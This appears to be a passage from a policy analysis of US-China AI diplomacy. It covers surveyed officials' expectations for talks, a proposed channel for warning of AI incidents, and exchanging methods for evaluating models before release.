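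Officials with experience of such talks don't expect much. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in them, and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group, most of whom had not negotiated with Beijing, was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small and came mostly from Kimmel's own professional contacts, but the gap between the two groups is still notable.

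The channel requires much less disclosure than the five ways of sharing results. A government reveals that something has gone wrong, perhaps when the other side is about to find out anyway, and doesn't have to disclose a model, a set of questions or a method. The recipient may be able to check the warning by looking at its own networks. But Karson and Koh's definition would exclude most evaluation results. If a developer's test showed that its unreleased model could design a nerve agent, and nothing escaped, there would be no incident to report. The warning would come only after some model, perhaps another company's, had done harm.

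Regular use could narrow that gap if the staff spent their quiet weeks comparing how they test models. Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the wider dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expressed this hope before the Shenzhen summit, and it covers methods, not results. Still, officials who had spent a year comparing methods could better judge a score if the other side ever shared one.
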